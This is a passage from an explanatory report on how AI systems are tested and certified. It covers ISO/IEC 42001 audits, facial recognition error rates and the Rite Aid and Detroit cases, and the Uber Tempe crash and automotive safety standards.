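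When the auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and cite their evidence. A major nonconformity is broadly one that casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and a minor one is more limited. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body need only accept the company's plan to correct it. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

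A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. Sigman describes these visits as shorter reviews that focus on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. Before the certificate expires, the company needs a recertification audit, which covers the whole management system again.

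The certification body must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if it refuses the periodic audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company does not fix the problem in the time allowed, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. This can be expensive for a company whose customers insist on certification. Microsoft, for example, requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, according to Sigman.

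None of this gives the certification body power over the forklifts. If its auditors find an immediate and significant safety risk, the lead auditor must report it to the company and, if possible, to the certification body, which may change or end the audit. The rules contain no general duty to tell a workplace safety inspector. The certification body needs the company's written consent to share information about it with third parties, unless the law or the certification rules require disclosure. A worker can complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether the management system is effective. But the certification body, the company and the worker decide together how much of the complaint and its resolution to make public.

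### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certification bodies

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. It also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls the audits "inspections" or "assessments". Without this ban, an auditor could be judging a test plan that a colleague wrote. But the certification body still depends on its clients' fees, and a dissatisfied client can switch to another.

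Certification bodies may assess whether a client is ready for an audit, but this is hard to separate from consulting. *ISO 42001*, a sales page from the certification body LRQA, offers an optional "gap analysis" in which an LRQA auditor helps a company find weak areas and nonconformities before the formal audit. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* suggests a similar exercise. An auditor who tells the warehouse company that it has no release criteria is probably assessing its readiness, but one who suggests a 2% miss rate as a criterion is consulting.

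ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems. The team must understand the technical area it is auditing, which for the forklifts would include computer vision.

Experienced auditors are scarce because the field is new. *LAAF* (2026) notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025 and describes the evidence on adoption as thin. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore allows lead auditors, until the end of 2027, to substitute experience of three information-security audits for the three AI audits normally required.

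### The warehouse under audit

Suppose the warehouse company applies for a certificate covering its forklift cameras, and its Statement of Applicability includes A.6.2.4. The auditors might make any of the following findings.

| What the auditors find | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| The company has no test plan or release criterion for the cameras | Major nonconformity, which blocks the certificate until the company corrects it |
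| It has a plan but no record of any results | Probably a major nonconformity, with the same effect |
| It set a limit of 1%, measured 2%, and put the trucks into use with no recorded reason | Major nonconformity, with the same effect |
| One tester's training record is missing | Minor nonconformity, for which the company needs an acceptable plan |
| It set a limit of 5% and measured 2% | Conformity |

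Auditors have some discretion over grading. They might treat a single missing report in an otherwise complete file as minor. Stricter grading makes sense for a system that can injure people, and the audit method that Surve and colleagues propose grades an unmet requirement as more serious when the evidence points to a high physical impact or consequences for safety.

The audit would achieve something useful by making the first three findings, because under the AI RMF no outsider routinely looks for them. A company could go years without noticing that it had never tested its cameras. Having to produce a plan and results may also lead the company to discover problems it would have wanted to fix anyway.

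The parcel depot and the cold store from the earlier example could both obtain certificates with a camera that misses 2% of people. That rate is within the cold store's limit of 5%. It exceeds the depot's limit of 1%, but the depot would still satisfy the auditors if it had recorded the failure and returned the trucks, as its procedure required. A third warehouse, whose camera misses one person in 10,000, would fail the audit if it had no plan and no records. The auditors check whether each company manages its risks in an orderly way, which is only loosely related to how often its cameras miss people.

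A company could also raise its limit from 1% to 3% after seeing the result. If it changed the document without approval, the auditors might object that it had bypassed its own procedure. If a director approved the change and recorded a reason, the auditors would have much less to object to. They could ask why the new limit is acceptable, and a weak answer might lead to a finding about the risk assessment, but they have no outside figure to compare the limit with.

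Auditors can do more about risks the company has overlooked. Suppose it tested the camera only in daylight but also runs a night shift. Clause 6.1.1 requires the company to determine its risks according to the system's intended use and the context in which it is used, so a risk assessment that ignores the night shift falls short, even if the test matches the plan. An auditor who knows something about cameras and visits at night could record a nonconformity, but the audit team may lack that knowledge or spend its time elsewhere.

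In a more detailed case of this kind, Surve and colleagues invented a company, Meridian Robotics, that develops and operates mobile robots. They wrote records for it and assessed them against their 159 questions. Meridian met the requirement on 143 questions and met it with room for improvement on one more. The other 15 were nonconformities, eight minor and seven major. Its conventional safety engineering was good, with an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances. Its handling of AI was weaker because it did not monitor its models' performance in service and had not fully checked a supplier's perception model. It had also left the network that carries stop messages to the robots outside the scope of its management system.

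Under the certification rules, Meridian would have to correct the seven major nonconformities before it could receive a certificate, so the audit would do some good. But 127 of the 159 questions concerned the company's governance, and only 32 related to a particular part of the robots' operation, such as sensing, control or human supervision. Surve and colleagues also rated the 143 satisfactory answers for evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system, and only 49 of them, or 34%, reached the top band. The share ranged from 22% to 46% with other cut-offs and ways of combining the scores. These percentages don't measure how real companies perform, because the records are invented and the researchers devised the scale. The case does show how a company could meet most of the standard's requirements with little evidence that it monitors its AI systems once they are running.

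### Reading a certificate

A certificate must identify the client, its sites, the standard, the certification body, the expiry date and the scope. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the version of the Statement of Applicability and a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The forklift maker is therefore not allowed to put the certification mark on its trucks.

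The scope statement is usually a sentence or two long and is worth reading carefully. Suppose the fictional developer of the forklift's detection software publishes a certificate with this scope: "The AI management system for the development and maintenance of pedestrian-detection software at the Leeds office, in accordance with Statement of Applicability version 2.1."

"AI management system" means the auditors assessed how the developer organises its work. "Development and maintenance" leaves out installation, so the certificate does not cover whoever mounts the camera on the truck and connects it to the brakes. "At the Leeds office" excludes a second team in another city, even if that team writes the part of the software that recognises people crouching. "Pedestrian-detection software" could cover every version or only some, so a buyer would have to ask. "Version 2.1" refers to a document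 that the certificate does not reproduce. Only that document shows whether the developer included A.6.2.4.

The buyer should ask for the Statement of Applicability, the release criteria and the latest test results. The developer can refuse to provide any of them and still keep its certificate. The certification body must, on request, confirm whether the certificate is valid and state its scope, although it can limit access to this information in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons.

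Whether a certificate is accredited also matters. Sigman recounts that, before ISO and IEC had published the final draft, one organisation claimed to be the first to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Sigman's employer sells accredited certification and so has a commercial interest in the distinction, but it is a real one, because before a certification body can issue accredited certificates, the accreditation body reviews its procedures and watches it carry out an audit.

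### What certifiers advertise

LRQA lists "Safety and reliability" among the benefits of certification and says that certification ensures, through rigorous testing, that a company's AI systems are safe and work as intended. This goes well beyond what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define its own testing and release criteria, and an auditor can confirm that it did so without knowing whether the tests were rigorous. Surve and colleagues state that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. LRQA's claim is also hard to reconcile with the accreditation rules, which forbid certification bodies from giving the market misleading information.

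DNV is more careful. It says that certification demonstrates a company's "commitment" to safe and responsible AI, and it repeatedly describes the certificate as covering "process governance". This wording is close to what the auditors check, though a customer reading quickly might still think that somebody had tested the product.

Other documents and services do examine individual AI systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for assessing the technical properties of a single AI system step by step. BSI (2025), which also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, advertises a separate service that tests AI models against quantifiable metrics for performance, robustness and fairness. Clients receive a confirmation letter about the models, which is closer to what the forklift buyer needs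 than a certificate for the supplier's management system.

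## What do these frameworks settle when a facial recognition system is deployed?

When a shop or a police force adopts facial recognition, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 can help it organise its decisions, but neither limits how many innocent people the system may flag. Specialised measurement standards define how to count these errors but do not set a limit either. In the United States, firmer rules came out of two legal cases, against a pharmacy chain and the city of Detroit.

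### Matching, thresholds and errors

Facial recognition software turns each image of a face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. One-to-one matching compares a person's face with a single stored photo, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against a passport. One-to-many matching compares a face with all those in a database, or "gallery". A shop might use it to spot people on a watchlist of suspected shoplifters, and a detective might use it to identify someone in a video.

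The software reports a match when the similarity score exceeds a threshold, which the customer can usually adjust. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a missed match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so one error rate means little unless the vendor also gives the other at the same threshold.

In one-to-many matching, the false positive rate also depends on the size of the gallery. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every ten million comparisons. If a shop checks each customer against a gallery of 10,000 people, each customer has roughly a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alert. With 50,000 people, the chance is about 0.5%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise one error in ten million comparisons while a shop with the smaller gallery wrongly flags about one customer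 in a thousand. These estimates treat the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true of real faces.

### Nine correct alerts out of 109

Suppose a shop's cameras see 100,000 people who are not on its watchlist and ten who are. Suppose also that the software has a false positive rate of 0.1% and detects 90% of the people on the list. It will raise about 100 false alerts and nine true ones, so about 8% of its alerts will be correct. A guard who trusts every alert will wrongly confront about eleven people for each listed person they stop.

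The 8% depends on how many listed people walk in, as well as on the two error rates. If 1,000 listed people walked in instead of ten, the same software at the same threshold would raise about 900 true alerts and 100 false ones, so 90% of the alerts would be right. The number in most shops is probably much closer to ten.

The shop could raise the threshold. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and the share of listed people found to 80%, there would be ten false alerts and eight true ones, so 44% of the alerts would be right. The system would also miss one more shoplifter. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alert. A false alert wastes a few seconds if the guard only takes a second look at the photo, but it can seriously harm an innocent person if the guard calls the police.

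When a detective searches with an image, the software returns the closest faces in the gallery, sometimes without requiring a minimum similarity score. If the culprit is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is the wrong person, however good the software is.

### Applying NIST's framework to Clearview AI

In *Application of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to Surveillance Technology*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) examined how the AI RMF would apply to Clearview AI, whose facial recognition software lets police forces search a database of faces collected from the internet, potentially more than 40 billion images. They relied on patents and other public information about the company and did not test its software.

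Swaminathan and Danks's procedure has six steps: assess the system, plan how to reduce its risks, adapt the organisation to the framework, hold workshops with stakeholders, monitor the system in use, and benchmark it. For the first step, they add a short matrix that covers the system's use, potential impact, data sources, complexity, legal requirements and autonomy. The matrix should help people without technical training see which questions to ask, but the ratings still depend on judgement. For example, they rate the autonomy of Clearview's system as high and note in the same cell that a human has to interpret the results. Another assessor could take that as a reason to rate it low.

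They are more specific than NIST about how clients use the technology. Before a client starts using it, the reviewer should ask whether the client's purpose is legal and ethical, how much suspicion should justify a search, whether the images are good enough, and whether another means of identification would work. Each client should have a certified operator. They also prefer outside consultants to the company's own staff for these assessments.

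Swaminathan and Danks also find gaps in the AI RMF. It offers little guidance on military uses, on combining different kinds of personal data, on when to delete data, or on what a parent company may do with data that its subsidiary collected. These are useful findings that an accuracy test would have missed, since a system could identify everyone correctly and still search photos that people never agreed to share.

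They leave much more open on accuracy. They recommend NIST's face recognition tests and five other benchmarks in a table with a "Pass Criteria" column. The entry for NIST's test is "Evaluates for accuracy, processing power, and resource usage". That describes what the test measures, so even a very poor algorithm would satisfy it by taking part. They conclude that Clearview need not shut down, because there is a potential path to ethical use, but they name no error rate that would change their minds. An organisation following their procedure would still have to set its own tolerance before applying Measure 2.6.

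Swaminathan and Danks say the framework highlights risks that might otherwise go unnoticed. Their case study is weak evidence for this because the main risks in their plan, including photo scraping, biased results and a February 2020 data breach, were already public.

### NIST's tests and ISO/IEC 19795

NIST's face recognition evaluations are separate from the AI RMF and much more concrete. Developers submit algorithms as compiled software, and NIST runs them on its own images without examining how they work. NIST's 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* report on one-to-many matching covers frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photos and "wild" images, and lists accuracy results next to the developers' names. By the following year, NIST was updating its one-to-many results roughly every month (NIST, 2020). It now calls the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

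The best algorithms do very well. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a false negative rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, at a fixed false positive rate. That is about one missed person in 670, compared with one in ten in the watchlist example. In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest one-to-many evaluation. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company reported first place in every mugshot scenario, including one with 12 million people in the gallery, and over 40% fewer errors in identifying people from visa images than its 2025 entry.

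These figures help a buyer compare products, but NIST does not set a pass mark. A 40% reduction could mean an error rate fell from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%. Ranks are also hard to interpret. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that an algorithm from the security company Entrust rose from 289th to 178th place in one category of the one-to-one test in January 2026, and ranked 131st in another. All of these vendors can say that NIST has tested their software.

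In December 2019, NIST also published a study of how accuracy differs between groups of people, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers and about 18 million images of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. In one-to-many matching, African American women had the highest rates of false positives, though some algorithms showed little or no difference between groups. According to *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, an April 2026 article from Biometric Update, NIST now finds very small differences in the most accurate algorithms. Most algorithms, however, are still more likely to misidentify women, older people and people with darker skin.

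An average can hide these differences, as with the forklift camera and crouching workers. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's 100,000 unlisted customers belong to a group with a false positive rate of 1%, and the rate for everyone else is 0.1%. The overall rate is only 0.19%, but the smaller group, a tenth of the customers, gets about 100 of the 190 false alerts.

The ISO/IEC 19795 series explains how to test all kinds of biometric systems and report the results. It distinguishes the rate of false matches per comparison from the rate of false positives per search, so a tester who follows it would not confuse one error in ten million comparisons with one in a thousand searches. It also describes three types of test. In a technology evaluation, testers run algorithms on stored images, as NIST does. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of the intended setting. An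 operational evaluation measures the system where people actually use it. Part 10, published in 2024, covers differences between demographic groups.

The series also helps testers decide how large a test should be. The 2006 edition of part 1 includes a rule of thumb that after 30 errors, testers can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the one they observed. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% that precisely, the shop would need about 30,000 independent passers-by. A busy shop could manage this during a pilot if somebody checked every alert. But ISO/IEC 19795 gives no guidance on whether 0.1% is acceptable, and no shop has to follow it.

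### Why a good laboratory score is not enough

A poor score in NIST's tests is a good reason to reject a product, but even top-ranked software needs further testing because a shop will use it on different images. The main dataset in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) consisted of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photos of 12.3 million people. A shop camera may capture a customer from above, wearing a hat, with sunlight behind them. NIST also tests on some harder images, but it cannot test on images from a camera that the shop has not yet installed.

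Police forces have a similar problem. Seven of the nine images that Detroit officers searched with in the year to 28 December came from security cameras, according to the police department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). Results on a mugshot benchmark are weak evidence of how well the software handles such images.

The product may also differ from what NIST tested. NIST describes the entries as prototypes from developers' research laboratories, and a shop might buy an older version or one that runs on cheaper hardware. The shop then sets its own match threshold and fills its own gallery, and both affect the error rates. NIST's test ends when the software produces its result, but a shop employee then has to decide whether the match is right and what to do next.

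A shop therefore needs a local test, ideally an operational evaluation as described in ISO/IEC 19795. The test would use the shop's own cameras, staff and gallery of reference images, and check each alert against something other than the software, such as an identity document.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, then a large American pharmacy chain, skipped this step, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law. Between 2012 and 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. In December 2023, the FTC (2023) filed a complaint against the company in federal court. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but said in a statement that it "fundamentally" disagreed with those about facial recognition.

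The system worked much like the watchlist in the example. Rite Aid had at least tens of thousands of people in its gallery and told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Cameras compared customers with the gallery, and when a score exceeded a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones. The alert generally did not show the score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from a marginal one. Rite Aid usually told employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

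The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it. The company did not ask its first vendor for test results, although the vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure the rate of false positives. It later switched to a second vendor, again without seeking evidence of accuracy.

Rite Aid's policy said that photos in the gallery should show an evenly lit face with a neutral expression and no glasses. But employees regularly added blurry or badly lit images, and one told a vendor that most of the images from the company's facial recognition cameras were inadequate. The policy also required employees to record the outcome of every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they failed to do so for about two thirds of alerts, so Rite Aid could not work out how often the system was wrong.

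The existing records suggest that the system was wrong very often. One image generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. Another, which a store in the Bronx added in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the company's total in that period. More than 99% of that image's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". Anyone who looked at these figures would have seen a problem with the image, but it stayed in the gallery.

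Rite Aid employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a photo of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores. Black, Asian and Latino customers were therefore more likely to encounter the system.

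An internal Rite Aid presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". A company that worked through NIST's Map function in good faith would have found it hard to list only that risk, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have objected to the missing records. Neither document existed when Rite Aid was using the system, so the case does not show whether they would have made a difference. Rite Aid already ignored its own rules on image quality, and it might have ignored further voluntary rules too.

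### The FTC's case and its order

The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair business practices and long predates facial recognition. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Rite Aid's customers could hardly avoid the system, because the company did not disclose it to them and told employees to keep it secret. The FTC did not need to show that the company had violated a technical standard. It also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security.

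The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. If it uses facial recognition after the ban, or another automated biometric system at any time, it must follow detailed testing rules.

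The company must test each system before deployment and at least once every twelve months. The test conditions must "materially replicate" those of actual use, including the method of capturing images and the role of employees. The test must measure how often the system's outputs are inaccurate by checking them against other evidence, such as government-issued identity documents. It must also identify the causes of errors and measure any statistically significant differences by race, sex, age or disability. The company must get consent from the people whose faces it uses in the test.

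Rite Aid must also review its gallery every month and remove any image associated with two or more inaccurate outputs. That threshold is one of the few firm numbers in the order, and Rite Aid would have had to remove the Bronx image quickly under it if employees had recorded the bad matches.

The order also bars Rite Aid from deploying or continuing to use a system if the company lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the outputs are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that errors could cause people substantial harm and does not promptly eliminate the risk. Under the order, Rite Aid can't raise its own tolerance until a system passes, as the cold store in the earlier example could with its forklifts, because the FTC can dispute its judgement in court.

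### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

The arrest of an innocent man, Robert Williams, led to a different kind of rule. In 2018, someone stole from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran an image from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which produced an old driver's licence photo of Williams as a possible match. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, officers then showed six photos to a Shinola employee who had not been there during the theft, and the employee picked Williams.

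The photo line-up did not independently confirm the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the person in the video, so a witness comparing photos with the same video was likely to pick him too. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this "essentially" a rigged line-up. The ACLU represented Williams and opposes police use of the technology, but its criticism of the line-up does not depend on that view.

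Under Detroit's first facial recognition policy, adopted in 2019, a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. A ban on relying solely on a match does little if officers can also rely on a line-up that repeats the software's mistake.

The city settled with Williams in June 2024, agreeing to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change its procedures. Police may no longer hold a line-up based solely on a facial recognition lead, and a lead combined with a line-up is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. Officers must also record the quality of the image they searched with and how many other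 photos of the suspect in the database did not come up as matches. If the software matched one old photo of Williams but missed several others, for example, that would be a reason to doubt the match. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The settlement restricts what officers can do with a search result, on the assumption that the software will sometimes be wrong. It does not require anyone to test the software or meet an error rate. Restricting use may be the more practical approach for police work, because each search uses a different image, and the software's average error rate is a poor guide to its accuracy on a single blurry still.

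Detroit police now run far fewer facial recognition searches. They ran 136 in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update. BridgeDetroit reports that they ran 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and that only one of those nine produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the policy changes it made in August 2024 under the settlement. The timing fits, although the number had already dropped somewhat before then.

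Fewer searches should mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the remaining searches may be no more accurate. The department says it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement also required an audit of past cases in which police had used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. In April 2026, the department told BridgeDetroit that it had completed the audit, but it did not immediately provide the findings.

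### Which documents create an enforceable duty to test?

The table applies the four conditions for an enforceable testing duty to the AI RMF, the measurement standards and the Rite Aid order.

| Condition | AI RMF | NIST's evaluations and ISO/IEC 19795 | Rite Aid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names who must test | No, each organisation assigns its own roles | No, developers and buyers take part by choice | Yes, Rite Aid |
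| Says what to measure, and how | In outline | Yes, in detail | Mostly, but it gives no number of trials |
| Sets a threshold or a rule for one | No, each organisation sets its own tolerance | No | Yes, in words, but it gives no maximum error rate |
| Gives an outsider power to check and act | No | No, although NIST publishes its results | Yes, the FTC and a federal court |

The order comes closest to meeting all four, and its weakest point is the threshold. Rite Aid needs evidence that the system's outputs are "likely to be accurate". In the watchlist example, only 8% of alerts were right, so the system would fail if "outputs" means alerts. But the order's definition of an output also includes a "determination", and a company could argue that the software makes one about every customer. By that measure, the software was right about 99.9% of the 100,010 customers, because it ignored nearly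 all of them. The FTC would probably insist on the first reading, since it complained that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis for thinking "any given match alert" was likely to be accurate. The order could have avoided this ambiguity by setting a maximum share of false alerts.

The order's fourth condition depends on the FTC's powers to investigate. The agency can demand records and sworn reports within 14 days, question employees who agree to an interview, and send in staff posing as customers. The order lasts at least 20 years. But it requires regular assessments by an outside professional only for information security, so Rite Aid could run the accuracy tests itself.

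The measurement standards could fill some of the gaps in the order. Rite Aid's evidence has to meet standards "generally accepted in the relevant scientific fields", and ISO/IEC 19795 is an obvious candidate. If it were used, a voluntary standard would help decide whether the company had complied with a binding order. This is unlikely to happen at Rite Aid, because the company closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*), more than three years before the ban was due to end. The order does not bind other retailers.

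## How is camera-based AI tested in cars and medical devices?

Developers of driverless cars and medical imaging software mostly test their own products. Standards for each sector give much more detailed guidance on testing than the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, but they rarely set a maximum miss rate. The sectors differ more in who checks the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed test evidence for most imaging AI before doctors could use it, whereas driverless car software needs no US federal approval before it goes on the road.

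### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, used the car's data to reconstruct what the system did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

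| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
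| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Radar produced the first classification, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produced the rest. The car had eleven cameras for driving, but no classification in the timeline is attributed to them. The crash is therefore evidence about how automated cars interpret their surroundings, not about cameras in particular.

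Whenever Uber's system reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around the woman. Because of concerns about false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, and not to brake hard at all if braking could not prevent the collision. The employee had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

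The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised how Uber managed risk. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at these employees but rarely reviewed the videos.

Uber had not prepared its software for people crossing roads away from crosswalks, although it knew they did so. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it used motorised dummies to train employees to watch for jaywalkers.

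If ISO/IEC 42001 had existed at the time, an auditor checking Uber against it would probably have noticed the missing safety plan. Finding that the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier path whenever it reclassified her would have required an engineering analysis. Uber later fixed this, and in its own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

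### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the relevant driving situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, on a scale from A to D. At level D, the standard offers a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation, which is more specific than anything in the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

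However, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. It worked as Uber had designed it, so even perfect hardware would not have saved the woman.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the hazards that remain when everything works as designed, a topic it calls "safety of the intended functionality". It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a study of an emergency braking system written while the standard was still a draft.

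Under ISO 21448, engineers look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that could make a system behave dangerously, such as a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. They decide whether the system's response is acceptable, change the design if it is not, and then test it. They also search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of, for instance by driving long distances or varying conditions in a simulator. The developer must set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not specify how often a system may miss a pedestrian.

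ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, more quickly than a full standard. Engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to consider the data as well as the finished software. For a pedestrian detector, they would ask whether the training images include people pushing bicycles at night, whether the test images are separate from the training images, and how the developer will notice if performance falls after the car goes into service.

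UL 4600, published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The developer must produce a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, including hazards, sensors, software, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. The developer must also explain why any omitted topic does not apply. UL 4600 does not prescribe a particular road test or pass mark. In 2019, the NTSB did not expect the draft standard to give comprehensive guidance on testing unfinished systems like Uber's on public roads.

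### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a type of assurance case, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a claim is true. The framework is for the US Department of Defense, but the definition applies equally to cars.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle around a business park at no more than 20 km/h. The shuttle uses cameras to detect pedestrians. The company and figures are fictional, and a complete case would have many more claims.

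| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the park's roads, in daylight or under working street lights, the shuttle stops for at least 99% of adults who walk into its path 10 metres or more ahead |
| Argument | The shuttle needs 6.6 metres to stop from its top speed, so it will stop in time if the detector recognises the person at 10 metres |
| Evidence | Brake tests on wet and dry roads, and 300 staged crossings without a miss, half of them at night |
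| Rebuttal | Everyone in the staged crossings was walking alone, so the detector might fail to track a person pushing a bicycle |
| Answer | The company changes the software to brake for any object entering the shuttle's path, whatever its classification, then runs 300 more crossings with bicycles, prams and wheelchairs |

The 6.6 metres is the distance the shuttle needs to stop from 20 km/h. It covers about 2.8 metres during a half-second delay before the brakes act, then another 3.9 metres if it slows at 4 metres per second squared. An outside engineer can check this calculation and challenge its assumptions. For example, the delay might be longer when the computer is busy, or the brakes might be weaker when the shuttle is full.

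The rebuttal matters because 300 successful trials can give false confidence if they all resemble each other. If the shuttle misses six people in the second set of trials, the company cannot keep its claim unchanged. It can improve the detector and retest, or narrow the claim, perhaps by keeping cyclists off the route. It would also need to explain what protects the remaining 1% of people. A real shuttle on a busy route would need a much lower miss rate, which takes a very large number of trials to demonstrate.

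Under the AI RMF, the company could have filed the same test results with a note that they were within its risk tolerance. A safety case also requires it to explain why the results support the claim, which gives a reviewer a specific argument to challenge. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a complete safety case for the part of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, although the system ran only in a simulator and under a narrow range of conditions.

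Safety cases can also be badly flawed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. The shuttle company could make the same mistake if it wrote its case after deciding to launch. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment partly for this reason, but the assessor still needs enough expertise to find the weak points and enough independence to report them.

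### Why the voluntary self-assessments fell short

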